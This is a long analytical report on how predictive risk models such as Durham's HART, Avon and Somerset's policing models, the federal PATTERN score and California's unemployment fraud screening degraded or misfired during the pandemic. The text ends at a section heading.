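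Urwin had raised the need to refresh the model in 2016. Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes (2018) proposed a checklist for police algorithms, called ALGO-CARE, in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*. The checklist includes how often forces should refresh their data. WIRED's *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* refers to alterations that Durham made to the algorithm, but the force had not answered questions about them when the article appeared. If the alterations did not include newer custody records, the training data were almost eight years old when the tool was retired.

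HART used suspects' postcodes, and a 2017 study quoted by Fair Trials warned that retraining the model on new arrests could set off a feedback loop like the one in crime maps.

### Avon and Somerset's 36,000 scores

Durham had one tool with a published test. Avon and Somerset had at least 23 models, including ones for burglary, domestic abuse and missing people, according to a June 2026 investigation by Wilding and Burgess for Liberty Investigates and WIRED, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*. The force's own *Data science* page mentions a higher number, 40 to 50 models since 2013.

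The reporters used public records requests to obtain more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of the models, covering 2017 to 2024. They gave the scores to Eticas, a company that audits algorithms. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision and that the performance of various models shifted sharply, which it called untypical of well-governed models in operational use. The burglary model's precision appeared to stay below 10 per cent for more than three years.

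The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model. A spokesperson said its automated audit kept producing results from a "static file" that nobody deleted when the force decided against using the model. If that is right, the model's poor precision did not send officers after the wrong people, but the explanation raises doubts about the audit. If the file held old predictions, which the audit compared with new crimes, precision could fall simply because the predictions were ageing. If the file also held old outcomes, the audit could not have detected any later change.

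Burglary is rare, so low precision alone is not evidence of stale data. Sudden swings suggest stale data more strongly, but they could also come from changed inputs, a different threshold or an error in the audit. The published findings do not date the swings or break the scores down by year, so they do not show whether the scores changed in 2020 or 2021, though the underlying data might.

Avon and Somerset Police's *Community Safety App and Early Intervention App* (2025), a response to a records request, lists the inputs of a model that predicts violent offending. They are counts of the offences linked to a person in the past 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and in the intervals between those points. These inputs stay current even if nobody retrains the model. During the 2020 lockdown, though, a man who usually got into fights outside pubs might have gone three months without an offence. The model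 would have given those months the same weight as in any other year, although he had only lost the opportunity to fight. They would have remained in his 24-month count until 2022.

The force says that it monitors its models regularly and updates or turns off those with problems. In 2020 a manager told The Bristol Cable, for *Cops need to come clean on predictive policing of 250,000 people*, that the force reviewed the models' accuracy every quarter, but it did not publish the reviews. The force also told Wilding and Burgess that its dedicated ethics group had never met because no model had raised a potential ethical issue, although its website says the group reviews every project. Outsiders have had trouble checking these claims. In July 2025 the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary* that the force had broken freedom of information law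 by leaving parts of a request about its reoffending model unanswered.

### The child-exploitation models lose their council data

The clearest decline at Avon and Somerset came from a missing data source. The force and Bristol City Council had developed two models that scored children in the city on their risk of exploitation, one for sexual exploitation and, from 2019, one for criminal exploitation. Both drew on the Think Family Database, which combines police, school, housing and health records on almost half a million people. The sexual-exploitation model searched for children who resembled about 1,000 known victims in anonymised records from the charity Barnardo's. Persistent absence from school or concerns about mental health raised a child's score. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* reports that social workers used the scores to decide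 which children to help first.

Gary Davies, who led the joint team, recalled that most of the output "told you what you already knew." Later, social workers increasingly found the scores wrong. Social Finance, a non-profit that reviewed the project for two councils in 2023, traced this to the police's decision to stop using Bristol's data and develop the algorithm on police records alone. The police wanted to score children the same way across all five council areas in the region but could not get data-sharing agreements with the other councils.

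Police records cover victims and suspects but leave out most of what schools and social services know. A child who had stopped attending school but had never come to police attention could now look safe. Staff said that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results, and one staff member complained that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars.

Stale training data did not cause this. Newer police records would not have put school absences back into the model, but restoring the council's data might have fixed it, even with the same years covered. Missing data and stale data would look much the same to a social worker, because in both cases a list that used to be roughly right starts to leave out children who should be on it.

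Social Finance tried to test the models itself but could find neither their source code nor a list of their variables. With the code, the reviewers could have scored past cases and compared the results with what later happened to the children. They could also have run the models with and without council data to measure how much losing that data mattered. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the accounts of staff and officials, and nobody can say how many children the models missed or whether they had worked well before the loss.

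According to a council disclosure obtained by The Bristol Cable (2026), the models were shut down in May 2023. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept a record of why. The council says that analytics never replaced professional judgement. Davies says staff did not rely on the scores, though one employee told Social Finance about going through a list of 30 names, emailing colleagues and checking details, until it took too much time. Staff like this employee, who knew the children, noticed the problem.

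### What the 2025 figures mean

Avon and Somerset Police still scores people for their risk of reoffending. In July 2025, in reply to a records request made in June, it released *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025), which gives audit results for nine models. The Offender model had an accuracy of 0.992, a precision of 0.755 and a recall of 0.339. About 75 of every 100 people it flagged reoffended, and it missed about 66 of every 100 people who reoffended.

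The accuracy figure looks far better only because few of the people scored reoffended. The three numbers together imply that about 1 per cent did, so a model that flagged nobody would have been correct about 99 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the real one.

The force also reported a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.712. This measure combines all four kinds of result, namely correct flags, wrong flags, missed cases and correct non-flags. It can never exceed the square root of precision times recall:

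$$\text{MCC} \le \sqrt{0.755 \times 0.339} \approx 0.51$$

The published figures therefore cannot all come from the same test. The model for adult violence has a reported precision of 0.985 and a recall of 0.996, but no one can predict repeat violence that well. Results so close to perfect usually mean that information about the outcome has leaked into the inputs. An audit with errors like these is poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of accuracy.

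### From one region to 43 forces

The British government is now funding similar tools nationally through PoliceAI, a body that will help introduce AI at all 43 police forces in England and Wales. Wilding and Burgess put its backing at £75 million, while *Safety Not Surveillance Bristol Townhall*, an event notice from the campaign group Open Rights Group, cites a plan announced in January 2026 to invest £115 million. PoliceAI is hosted by the College of Policing, whose head, Andy Marsh, was chief constable of Avon and Somerset while the force was expanding its use of models. He has promised that tools will be rigorously evaluated before they spread.

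Police AI can also fail for reasons unrelated to stale training data. In 2025 Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that generates text, gave West Midlands Police a reference to a football match that never took place. This error was a fabrication, whereas a stale model applies patterns that did exist in its training data.

### Meeting an emergency with a model already in decline

HART's fall to 53.8 per cent accuracy and the loss of Bristol's council data both happened without an emergency. An agency that enters an emergency with such a model has little accuracy left to lose, and may not know how much the model has already lost. If the only reliable test is several years old, nobody can tell how much of the decline came from the crisis and how much came before it.

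An emergency can also remove a model's inputs as abruptly as the police decision did in Bristol. When schools close, they stop recording ordinary absences, so a model that treats absence as a warning sign loses that input for every child at once. An agency that has kept its source code and a list of variables can at least test the model without the missing input, which Bristol's reviewers could not have done.

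Durham could not quickly check HART's forecasts against outcomes, because each forecast covered two years. When Britain locked down in March 2020, the force could know the full results only for people arrested before March 2018. It would have had to wait until March 2022 to check the forecasts it made in the month lockdown began, and by then it had stopped using HART.

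## Choosing federal prisoners for home confinement in 2020

In March 2020 the Attorney General put PATTERN, the risk score of the US federal prisons, to a new use: helping to choose which prisoners could serve their sentences at home during the pandemic. PATTERN kept most of its accuracy, whereas Durham's tool lost accuracy at the task its developer had built it for. The Federal Bureau of Prisons had meanwhile made PATTERN's lowest risk level harder to reach, and reviewers later found mistakes in the data behind the score. Life outside prison had also changed since the years covered by the training data, although this probably mattered least.

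### How PATTERN scores a prisoner

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Department of Justice to rate every federal prisoner as a minimum, low, medium or high risk of reoffending. Prisoners rated minimum or low can earn extra time credits towards early release by completing programmes. Outside researchers built a tool called PATTERN to produce the ratings, and the Department of Justice's *First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* introduced it in July 2019.

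PATTERN has four scales, because it scores men and women separately and predicts two outcomes for each. General recidivism is a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release. Arrests for traffic offences other than drink-driving do not count. Violent recidivism is an arrest for a suspected act of violence in the same period. The developers fitted the scales to 149,269 people released in the fiscal years 2009 to 2013, then validated them on 73,701 people released in 2014 and 2015. In the two samples combined, about 47 per cent of people met the general definition and 15 per cent met the violent one.

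Version 1.2, in use in 2020, had 15 inputs. The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) classed eleven as dynamic, meaning they can change during a sentence. These included disciplinary incidents, completed programmes, drug treatment and education. The other four were age, criminal history, a violent current offence and sex-offender status. Each input added or subtracted points, which the developers obtained by multiplying a statistical model's weights by 100. On the general scale for men, for example, each step between the six age bands had a weight of 0.07, or 7 points, so a man over 60 got no points for age and a man of 25 or younger got 35.

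Suppose a hypothetical prisoner is serving a sentence for fraud and has almost no criminal record, no incidents, three completed programmes, a high-school diploma and no drug problem. At 45, he scores −3 on the general scale and 1 on the violent scale, both minimum risk. At 28, with everything else the same, he scores 11 and 9, both low risk. When the two scales give different risk levels, the Bureau uses the higher one.

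### A new use for the score

In the Department of Justice memo *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic*, dated 26 March 2020, Attorney General William Barr told prison staff to weigh a prisoner's age, vulnerability to the virus, conduct and PATTERN score, and the prison's security level, among other factors. The legal news site Law & Crime reported that a prisoner whose score was "anything above a minimum" would get no priority. The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law that Congress passed that week, let the Bureau send people home earlier in their sentences than before. In a second memo in early April, *Increasing Use of Home Confinement at Institutions Most Affected by COVID-19*, Barr told the Bureau to start with the worst-hit prisons.

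The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Brief Technical Evaluation Report* (2024) lists the conditions the Bureau set for home confinement in April 2020. To qualify, a prisoner had to have a medical risk factor for COVID-19, a minimum or low security level, a clean disciplinary record for the previous year, no violent or gang-related misconduct, a home to go to and a minimum-risk PATTERN rating.

The Bureau of Prisons used PATTERN for a new purpose in choosing prisoners for home confinement. The developers had tested it as a forecast of arrests in the three years after release. People in home confinement are still serving their sentences in the Bureau's custody, and the Bureau can send them back to prison. Nobody had tested how well the score predicted offending under those conditions.

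The score also does not include health. A man over 60 with the longest criminal history starts with 40 points on the general scale. The maximum credit for programmes, work training, education and drug treatment reduces this to 17, still well above the minimum-risk limit. He could therefore never meet the April 2020 standard, no matter how ill he was or how well he behaved.

The memo also set a stricter risk cutoff than the First Step Act. Prisoners rated minimum or low risk could earn extra time credits under the Act, but Barr's memo gave priority for home confinement only to those rated minimum.

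### The threshold drops from 21 to 6

In late April 2020 Blayne Davis, a 38-year-old serving a sentence for investment fraud at a prison camp in Louisiana, learned that he had scored 7 on the violent scale. The July 2019 report put men with a score of 21 or less at minimum risk, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *FSA Training Plan* gave staff the same limit. But staff at the camp told Davis that he was low risk and gave him a chart that set the limit at 6.

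ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, traced the chart to a 20-page draft policy that the Bureau had not published. A spokesman confirmed that the Bureau had revised the risk categories without informing the public. He said that the 2019 report was interim and had promised updates. The January 2020 update described new inputs but did not mention stricter categories. The Department of Justice published new limits in June, in its *First Step Act Implementation Fiscal Year 2020 90-Day Report* (2020). Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told ProPublica that changing the cut points effectively changes the instrument.

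The limits of 21 and 6 are not directly comparable, because the Department had also changed the points for each input. The longest criminal history, for instance, went from 10 points to 20 on the violent scale for men. Comparing how many people fell below each limit is more informative. Under the 2019 version, 49 per cent of released prisoners rated minimum on the violent scale, and 4 per cent of those were later arrested for violence. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives figures of 20 per cent and 1 per cent for version 1.2. The release years differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap.

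The developers first set the limit for violent rearrest at a third of the average rate and later lowered it to a fifth, using the same release records both times. The stricter limit therefore came from a decision to accept less risk, and newer training data would not have reversed that decision.

The effect on a prisoner's overall level was smaller, because a minimum rating requires a low score on both scales. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives ratings for all 122,891 men in federal custody on 28 November 2020. Of these, 22,480 rated minimum on the general scale and 18,530 rated minimum on both. The violent scale therefore kept 3,950 men out of the lowest level, about 18 per cent of those who qualified on the general scale. Most of these men would probably have qualified under the 2019 limit, which excluded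 hardly anyone who rated minimum on the general scale.

The stricter limit can explain only part of the slow pace of transfers. By 21 May 2020 the Bureau had moved about 3,050 people to home confinement, or 1.8 per cent of those under its supervision. That November, about 20,500 people still rated minimum risk under the stricter rules. Many of them may have lacked a medical risk factor or a suitable home, and staff also had wide discretion.

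On 19 May 2020 a federal judge told officials at the Elkton prison in Ohio to consider low-risk prisoners too, and the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to halt the order. In April 2021 the Bureau of Prisons began to accept low-risk prisoners at all its prisons, a change under which Davis's score of 7 would have qualified. Based on the November 2020 figures, the change roughly tripled the number of men with a qualifying score, from 18,530 to 55,334.

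At the same time, the Bureau began requiring prisoners to have served half their sentence, or a quarter if they had 18 months or less left, and to have no current or past offence involving violence, sex or terrorism.

### Mistakes in the inputs and the arithmetic

The First Step Act gave the Department 210 days to develop and release the system, and a government shutdown took up some of that time. In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice, the Department's research agency, hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque to review the result. They found that the developers had defined several inputs wrongly. In the training data, the developers had counted every programme a prisoner joined instead of only those completed, and had treated each day of work in a prison factory as a separate work programme. The developers had also used people's age at release, whereas staff scored prisoners by their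 age at assessment.

When the reviewers corrected the inputs and refitted the model to the same release records, 37 of its 60 weights changed. In the November 2020 population, 1,807 men moved from minimum to low risk and 645 moved from low to minimum. The mistakes had therefore made it easier overall for men to qualify for home confinement, but had also given the other 645 a rating that denied them priority. These numbers are approximate because the reviewers chose new limits for the risk levels to keep each level about the same size as before.

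The instructions for staff contained further errors. On the violent scale for men, they doubled the correct number of points for a recent serious incident. This probably kept almost nobody from going home in 2020, because the extra points went only to men with such an incident in the past year, whom the Bureau excluded anyway. The instructions also set the minimum-risk limit on the general scale for men at 10 instead of 8, which favoured some prisoners.

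Staff also made mistakes on the forms, which they filled in by hand until August 2021. When the Bureau's researchers recalculated the ratings of everyone in custody in November 2020, more than 20 per cent did not match what staff had recorded. That is about twice the share of men whose level changed when the reviewers corrected the model. Mismatches were most common on complicated inputs, such as incident reports and programmes. Newer training data would not have fixed these errors or the wrong definitions.

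The pandemic directly affected one group of inputs, because prisons cut back their programmes and prisoners had fewer chances to earn points by completing them. A man who would have finished his fourth programme in the spring of 2020 missed two points on the general scale and one on the violent scale, although nothing about him had changed. Davis needed only one point, but another class would not have earned it, because he had already completed more than 30 and the scale gives no further credit after 11.

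### What happened to the people sent home

By May 2023 the Bureau had placed 13,204 people in home confinement under the CARES Act and returned 521 of them to prison, about 4 per cent. Only 22 of those returns were for new crimes, or one for every 600 people placed.

The small number of new crimes is good evidence that the policy did little harm to public safety, but it does not show that PATTERN had overpredicted these prisoners' risk. The Bureau chose them partly because PATTERN rated them unlikely to reoffend, so few new crimes would be expected even if its scores were accurate. Most had also passed checks on their conduct, security level and housing, which could have kept the number low even if the scores were useless.

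Testing for overprediction requires comparing predicted and actual rates for the same outcome over the same period. New crimes during supervised confinement are a much narrower outcome than any arrest in the three years after release, so the year after people left custody gives a closer comparison. In the Bureau's 2024 study, 3.6 per cent of people who had been in CARES Act home confinement were arrested or returned to prison in that year. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) provides a benchmark from people released in fiscal year 2019. Among those rated minimum on the general scale of a later version of PATTERN, 5.3 per cent of men and 3.3 per cent of women reoffended within a year. Any overprediction in the lowest group was probably modest.

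There is no comparable evidence about the people who stayed in prison because of their scores. The Bureau could have found out whether PATTERN exaggerated the danger from men like Davis only by sending some of them home. It did so after April 2021, but its study does not report separate results for minimum-risk and low-risk prisoners.

In the Bureau's study, Jason Gwinn tried to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of who was selected by matching people with CARES Act placements to others with similar PATTERN levels, ages, sentences, health and disciplinary records.

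| Arrested or returned to prison | CARES Act placement | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| During home confinement, before matching | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| During home confinement, after matching | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| In the year after release, before matching | 3.6% | 13.0% |
| In the year after release, after matching | 3.7% | 5.0% |

Before matching, the difference in reoffending after release was more than nine percentage points. It shrank to 1.3 points when Gwinn compared similar people, so most of the apparent success came from selection. The remaining difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared when Gwinn also required the comparison group to have spent time in home confinement. Perhaps being at home before release reduces reoffending whichever law permits it, or perhaps people whom staff trust with home confinement differ in ways the records do not capture.

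During home confinement, 4.2 per cent of the CARES Act group failed, against 1.3 per cent of the comparison group, but the CARES Act group could stay at home for much longer and so had more time to fail. After accounting for time, Gwinn estimated that their risk of failing at any given moment was 27 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The matching left out most of the CARES Act group, since only 4,511 of about 12,000 had a close enough counterpart.

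In principle, a better test would have compared men who scored 6 on the violent scale with men who scored 7. The two groups were almost alike, but only the men who scored 6 could qualify, so the comparison would have come close to an experiment. Gwinn considered this design and rejected it, partly because the Bureau had recorded only each prisoner's risk level and not the total score.

### Whether the training data had gone stale

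In *Danger Ahead* (2018), an article about bail reform, Logan Koepke and David Robinson gave the name "zombie predictions" to stale forecasts that a tool makes from data predating a reform. If a court starts sending defendants text-message reminders, for example, more of them turn up for hearings. A tool trained on data from before the reminders still assigns the old, higher risk, so judges may detain people whom the reform has made safe to release.

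PATTERN's predictions could have been wrong in the same way in 2020. The outcomes in its training data ended by September 2016, long before the CARES Act allowed longer periods at home. If those periods lowered reoffending, the predictions were too high, and fewer people scored below a cutoff that the developers had based on a rearrest rate. The matched study does not establish that this happened, but it leaves the possibility open.

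The pandemic could also have raised or lowered reoffending. Former prisoners lost jobs and support, but closed shops and bars meant fewer opportunities for some crimes, and police in some places reportedly made fewer minor arrests. The yearly reviews required by the First Step Act provide a partial test, because they applied version 1.3, the corrected model, to later groups of released prisoners and followed each group for three years.

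| Fiscal year of release | General recidivism | Violent recidivism | AUC, men, general | AUC, men, violent | Violent recidivism, men rated minimum on the violent scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | 45.4% | 15.0% | 0.784 | 0.767 | 1.4% |
| 2016 | 44.5% | 14.6% | 0.790 | 0.777 | 1.3% |
| 2017 | 44.6% | 15.9% | 0.789 | 0.770 | 1.4% |
| 2019 | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.775 | 0.770 | 1.5% |

The pandemic began between about six and 17 months after the 2019 group left prison, so it covered most of their follow-up. PATTERN still ranked them almost as well as it ranked earlier groups. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports AUCs of 0.76 to 0.78 across the four scales for people released in fiscal year 2018, whose follow-up ended in September 2021.

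The general recidivism rate hardly changed after 2015 and was only slightly lower than the 47.7 per cent in the corrected training data. Violent recidivism rose from 15.2 per cent in those data to 17.2 per cent for the 2019 group. Part of this rise was an input shift, since 31 per cent of the 2019 group had a violent current offence, compared with 26 per cent in the training data. Men with the same rating had also become somewhat more likely to be arrested for violence. Among men rated high-risk, the rate rose from 35.0 per cent for those released in 2014–2015 to 38.7 per cent for those released in 2019. The old data therefore led to slight underprediction on the violence scale, whereas Koepke and Robinson had feared overprediction.

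The men who mattered most in April 2020 were those near the bottom of the violent scale, and their rate stayed close to 1.5 per cent throughout. A model refitted to newer records would therefore probably have put a similar number of men in the lowest level, though not necessarily the same men, as the Chicago study of young people's arrests showed.

These reviews are limited as evidence about 2020. They calculated the scores by computer from corrected inputs, so they do not measure the accuracy of the ratings staff calculated by hand. They also followed people after ordinary releases. Steady rates could hide changes that cancelled each other out, such as fewer arrests during the lockdowns and more afterwards.

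### The argument over race

On 3 April 2020, a week after Barr's memo, a coalition of civil-rights groups objected to the use of PATTERN (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Letter to Attorney General Barr*, 2020). According to the ACLU's *Coalition Letter*, they wanted Barr to rescind the memo, use the wider powers to reduce the prison population immediately and stop relying on PATTERN to decide who could go home. Civil-rights groups had already warned that the tool was likely to perpetuate racial disparities.

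The Department's own 2019 figures support that warning where a rule favoured only minimum-risk prisoners. PATTERN rated 30 per cent of white male prisoners as minimum risk, but only 7 per cent of Black male prisoners. Black men were therefore much less likely to qualify, whatever their medical needs.

The Department had defended PATTERN in its January 2020 update, before the pandemic. It reported that the AUCs were similar for each racial group, at 0.80 for white men and 0.78 for Black men on the general scale. It had also removed two inputs that might carry bias, age at first conviction and whether a prisoner had surrendered voluntarily, which lowered accuracy by about one per cent. Critics wanted the tool to predict convictions rather than arrests, since police arrest some innocent people. The Department replied that about half of the reconviction data were missing, and that a trial can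 end long after the three-year follow-up.

The missing data are a serious practical obstacle, but similar AUCs do not resolve the coalition's objection, because they do not show how many members of each group score below a cutoff or whether people with the same score have the same risk.

The 2021 review found that Black men were less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score on the general scale. The gap was not significant for people released in 2014 and 2015, but the scale overpredicted Black men's risk relative to white men's by 2 per cent for 2016 releases and 3 per cent for 2017 releases. The reviewers thought this might be a trend. If so, the training data were going stale for Black men in particular, which the steady AUCs did not reveal. But an error of that size can explain only a small part of the difference between 30 and 7 per cent, and some of the violent scales underpredicted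 risk for Black prisoners.

In April 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland changed the limits on the general scales to reduce racial disparities and let more people earn extra time credits. For men, the top of the low-risk band rose from the 32 points proposed four months earlier to 39, and the minimum-risk limit fell from 11 to 5. The lower minimum-risk limit would have made home confinement harder to get under Barr's original rule, but by then the Bureau was also accepting low-risk prisoners.

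## Fraud scores on California unemployment claims

California has disclosed far less about the software it used to check unemployment claims for fraud at the end of 2020 than the Department of Justice did about PATTERN, whose published inputs and points let reviewers test the score on later groups of prisoners. The state stopped payment on more than a million claims the software had flagged, at least 600,000 of which turned out to be legitimate. Outdated assumptions about what fraud looks like may explain some of these mistakes, but much of the harm came from the state's decision to stop payments before letting people prove their identity.

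### A surge of claims and a programme with fewer checks

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) normally receives about 40,000 unemployment claims a week. In the first two months of the pandemic it received an average of 500,000, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), a briefing from the state legislature's nonpartisan advisers. EDD's automatic checks compared each claim with social security, driving-licence and payroll records. About 40 per cent of applications went to staff for a manual check, often because of a missing detail or a small discrepancy. Staff could process about 2,000 a day, but an average of 24,000 a day arrived from May to July 2020. The backlog peaked at 1.7 million claims in September.

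In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which paid self-employed people whom ordinary unemployment insurance did not cover. They had no employer to confirm their earnings from payroll records or object to a false claim. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) backdated new claims automatically, so a first payment could be worth several thousand dollars. Applications to the programme surged that summer, and much of the surge was fraudulent.

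EDD stopped the automatic backdating in September. In October it introduced ID.me, a service that compares a claimant's selfie with an identity document. Applications to the new programme fell sharply, but nearly 10 million claims predated ID.me.

### The December suspensions

In December 2020 EDD hired Thomson Reuters, which had bought the fraud-detection company Pondera that March, to screen these older claims. The software flagged 3.5 million of them, according to *Local, State and Federal Law Enforcement Collaborate to Protect Californians* (2021), an announcement by the governor's emergency office, Cal OES. EDD had already disqualified about 1.9 million of these. On 26 December it stopped payment on the rest, which Cal OES put at 1.4 million, although its other figures imply about 1.6 million. EDD later told 1.1 million of the claimants to verify their identity through ID.me.

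EDD did not warn the claimants whose accounts it suspended. It announced the suspensions in a weekend tweet that did not explain how to get payments restored, according to CBS News' *EDD Suspends 'High Risk' Accounts To Weed Out Fraud*. EDD began sending notifications on 6 January. ABC10 reported that payments could take up to 30 days to resume after a claimant supplied proof of identity. In a letter on the letterhead of the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2021), EDD's director gave a shorter time of two to three days in most cases, and seven to ten days where a name or date of birth did not match. Anyone whom ID.me could not verify automatically also needed a live video interview, which was difficult in areas without good broadband.

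### How often the flags were right

By February 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office put the number of legitimate claims among the 1.1 million the software had flagged at 600,000 or more. The software's precision was therefore at most about 45 per cent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, calls this an accuracy rate of 46 per cent in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), but accuracy would also count the legitimate claims that the software left alone.

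The 45 per cent figure leaves out the flagged claims EDD had already disqualified. If all of those were fraudulent, precision across the full 3.5 million flags could have been as high as 83 per cent. However, those flags did not stop payments, and many of the earlier disqualifications may have been wrong. Recall is unknown because EDD has not published an estimate of fraud among the roughly six million claims the software did not flag.

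A strike team appointed by the governor found that EDD's manual reviewers uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged, a precision of 0.2 per cent. The gap between this and the software's 45 per cent exaggerates the software's advantage. The strike team counted only fraud that staff had uncovered, whereas the 45 per cent figure is based on counting everyone who had not been cleared as fraudulent. The software also screened claims from the whole summer surge, when fraud was common, which made high precision easier to achieve.

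A fairer comparison is possible because EDD waived one of its older identity alerts from April to August 2020, wrongly believing that other safeguards would stop the payments. According to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021), EDD paid almost 77,000 claims whose owners it could not identify and 93,000 whose owners it later identified. If everyone in the unidentified group was a fraudster, the alert's precision on those claims was also about 45 per cent. The claims behind the two figures differ, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the new software was much more precise than the alert.

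### Why silence is not proof of fraud

The half a million claimants who were not cleared were not all proven to have committed fraud. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reported what had happened to the 1.1 million by mid-February 2021, but its categories do not add up to that total.

| Outcome by mid-February 2021 | Claimants |
|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 |
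| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

If only the last group was fraudulent, the software's precision was about 6 per cent. The true figure could be anywhere between that and 45 per cent.

The number of claimants found to be legitimate also kept rising. By 16 February, ID.me had cleared 415,848 people. Counting the rest as fraudsters would have put the software's precision at 62 per cent, but the state later accepted at least 184,000 of them as legitimate.

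The State Auditor found that EDD treated disqualifications for not responding as evidence that it had deterred fraud. EDD reasoned that impostors often cannot produce identity documents, which is true, but honest people also fail to respond. The Legislative Analyst's Office pointed out that many claimants had used up their benefits and had little reason to log in, while others may have given up after failing to send their documents. KQED's *Up to 1 Million Unemployment Claims Could Face Disqualification, EDD Says* noted that the official count left out people who had tried to verify their identity and could not get through.

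EDD later sent about 1.4 million notices asking recipients of the new federal benefit to prove that they had been working. By the time it reported the results, nearly one in five had replied, and EDD had found more than 90 per cent of them eligible. The people who replied were probably more honest than average, so this does not show that the others were eligible too. But if everyone who did not reply had committed fraud, about four-fifths of the recipients contacted would have been fraudsters, a far larger share than the state's own estimates of fraud in the programme imply.

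EDD drew the same conclusion about doctors and other medical providers who certify disability claims. It flagged 27,000 accounts, and 485 providers verified their identity. EDD called about 98 per cent of the accounts likely fraudulent. A response rate below 2 per cent suggests that most were fraudulent, but it does not identify which ones. Investigating a random sample of the accounts whose holders did not respond would have given a better estimate of how many were fraudulent.

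### The state's case for the software

The state estimated that there was $18.7 billion of fraud in the new federal programme and $1.3 billion in ordinary state benefits. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the $1.3 billion estimate was probably much too high, because it counted people who had not responded, and suggested that $100 million might be closer. It did not make the same objection to the $18.7 billion estimate.

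Some of the evidence is hard to explain without fraud. More than 1,700 claims came from a single address, and EDD paid about $810 million on claims in the names of 45,000 prisoners, according to the California State Auditor's *Fact Sheet* (2021). Identity theft also hurts the people impersonated, who may receive demands for tax or repayment, or find a false claim in their name when they lose their own jobs.

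EDD was under pressure to act quickly. A federal watchdog had warned it in May 2020 to expect at least $1.2 billion in fraud, and the State Auditor later criticised it for waiting too long. By early January 2021 it had paid $19.5 billion to 1.2 million claimants whom it was asking to prove their identity.

But the State Auditor found that EDD had never measured how reliably any of its tools detected fraud. State law required periodic reviews of anti-fraud practices, but EDD could not show that it had done one since 2015. It was also making some people verify their identity again after they had passed ID.me's check, without having tested whether the second check caught anything ID.me had missed.

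A 2021 law required EDD to assess its tools every year. The first edition of EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, which covers the period to the end of 2022, credits the Thomson Reuters software with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims worth $6.1 billion in 2020. It concludes that the software met needs that EDD's other processes did not. It also reports that the software had all eight features on a list of industry standards, including data matching and address mapping.

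The assessment describes a test of the software's accuracy but does not publish the numbers. The test counts a prediction as correct if it matches EDD's final decision on the claim. If EDD disqualified someone for not responding, the test could therefore count the flag as correct even if the claim was honest. Accenture, a consultancy that EDD had paid to advise it on fraud, helped with the assessment.

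The vendor, Thomson Reuters, said that California had used Pondera's technology to prevent $60 billion in fraudulent claims, according to Miller's *Thomson Reuters Uses Pondera in New Anti-Fraud Tool*. That is much higher than EDD's figures for 2020 and 2021, which together come to about $10.5 billion.

### What is known about the model

In its reply to the auditor, EDD (2021) described the criteria used in December 2020 only as "industry standard". Its annual fraud report, *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2021), mentions checks against prison records, birth records and other databases held by Thomson Reuters. The first tools assessment lists more signs the software can look for, including claimants who share a home address, email address or internet connection, claims in the names of dead people, and fictitious employers.

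EPIC obtained more detail from other governments, though California may have used different rules. In Washington, DC, the software produced a score from 0 to 100, based partly on the number and severity of alerts about a person or others in the household. Pondera's documents described rules trained on past benefit records and commercial data. The food aid alerts that EPIC lists include frequent changes of address and two households using the same internet connection.

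EDD's published assessments omit the weight given to each sign of fraud, the threshold for stopping a payment, and the years and programmes used for the baseline. State law allows EDD to withhold these details so that fraudsters cannot exploit them. EDD itself did not have full access because Thomson Reuters treated some of the information as proprietary.

Any baseline from before the pandemic may well have been stale. It could not have included claims from a federal programme that did not yet exist. California's own records would also have contained few cases of people claiming in someone else's name. In 2019 EDD recorded more than 110,000 overpayments due to fraud, but investigated only 14 such cases. A model trained on those records might have learned mainly to spot people who hid their earnings. A shared address may also have become a weaker sign of fraud, as in the invented example of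 100,000 claims.

Other checks do not depend on old patterns in this way. A match with a current list of prisoners can be wrong because a claimant's details are similar to a prisoner's, but newer training data would not fix that.

In January 2022 EDD and Thomson Reuters recalibrated the rules so that alerts would affect fewer legitimate claimants. The 2023 edition of EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* says that regular recalibration keeps the filters in line with the "evolving behaviors of legitimate customers and fraudsters." This is consistent with the original rules being stale, but they could also have been too broad from the start. EDD could test this by running the recalibrated rules on the December 2020 claims and counting how many of the 600,000 legitimate ones they still flag. It has not published such a test, so outsiders can't tell how many of the mistakes came from old data.

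### The choice to suspend first

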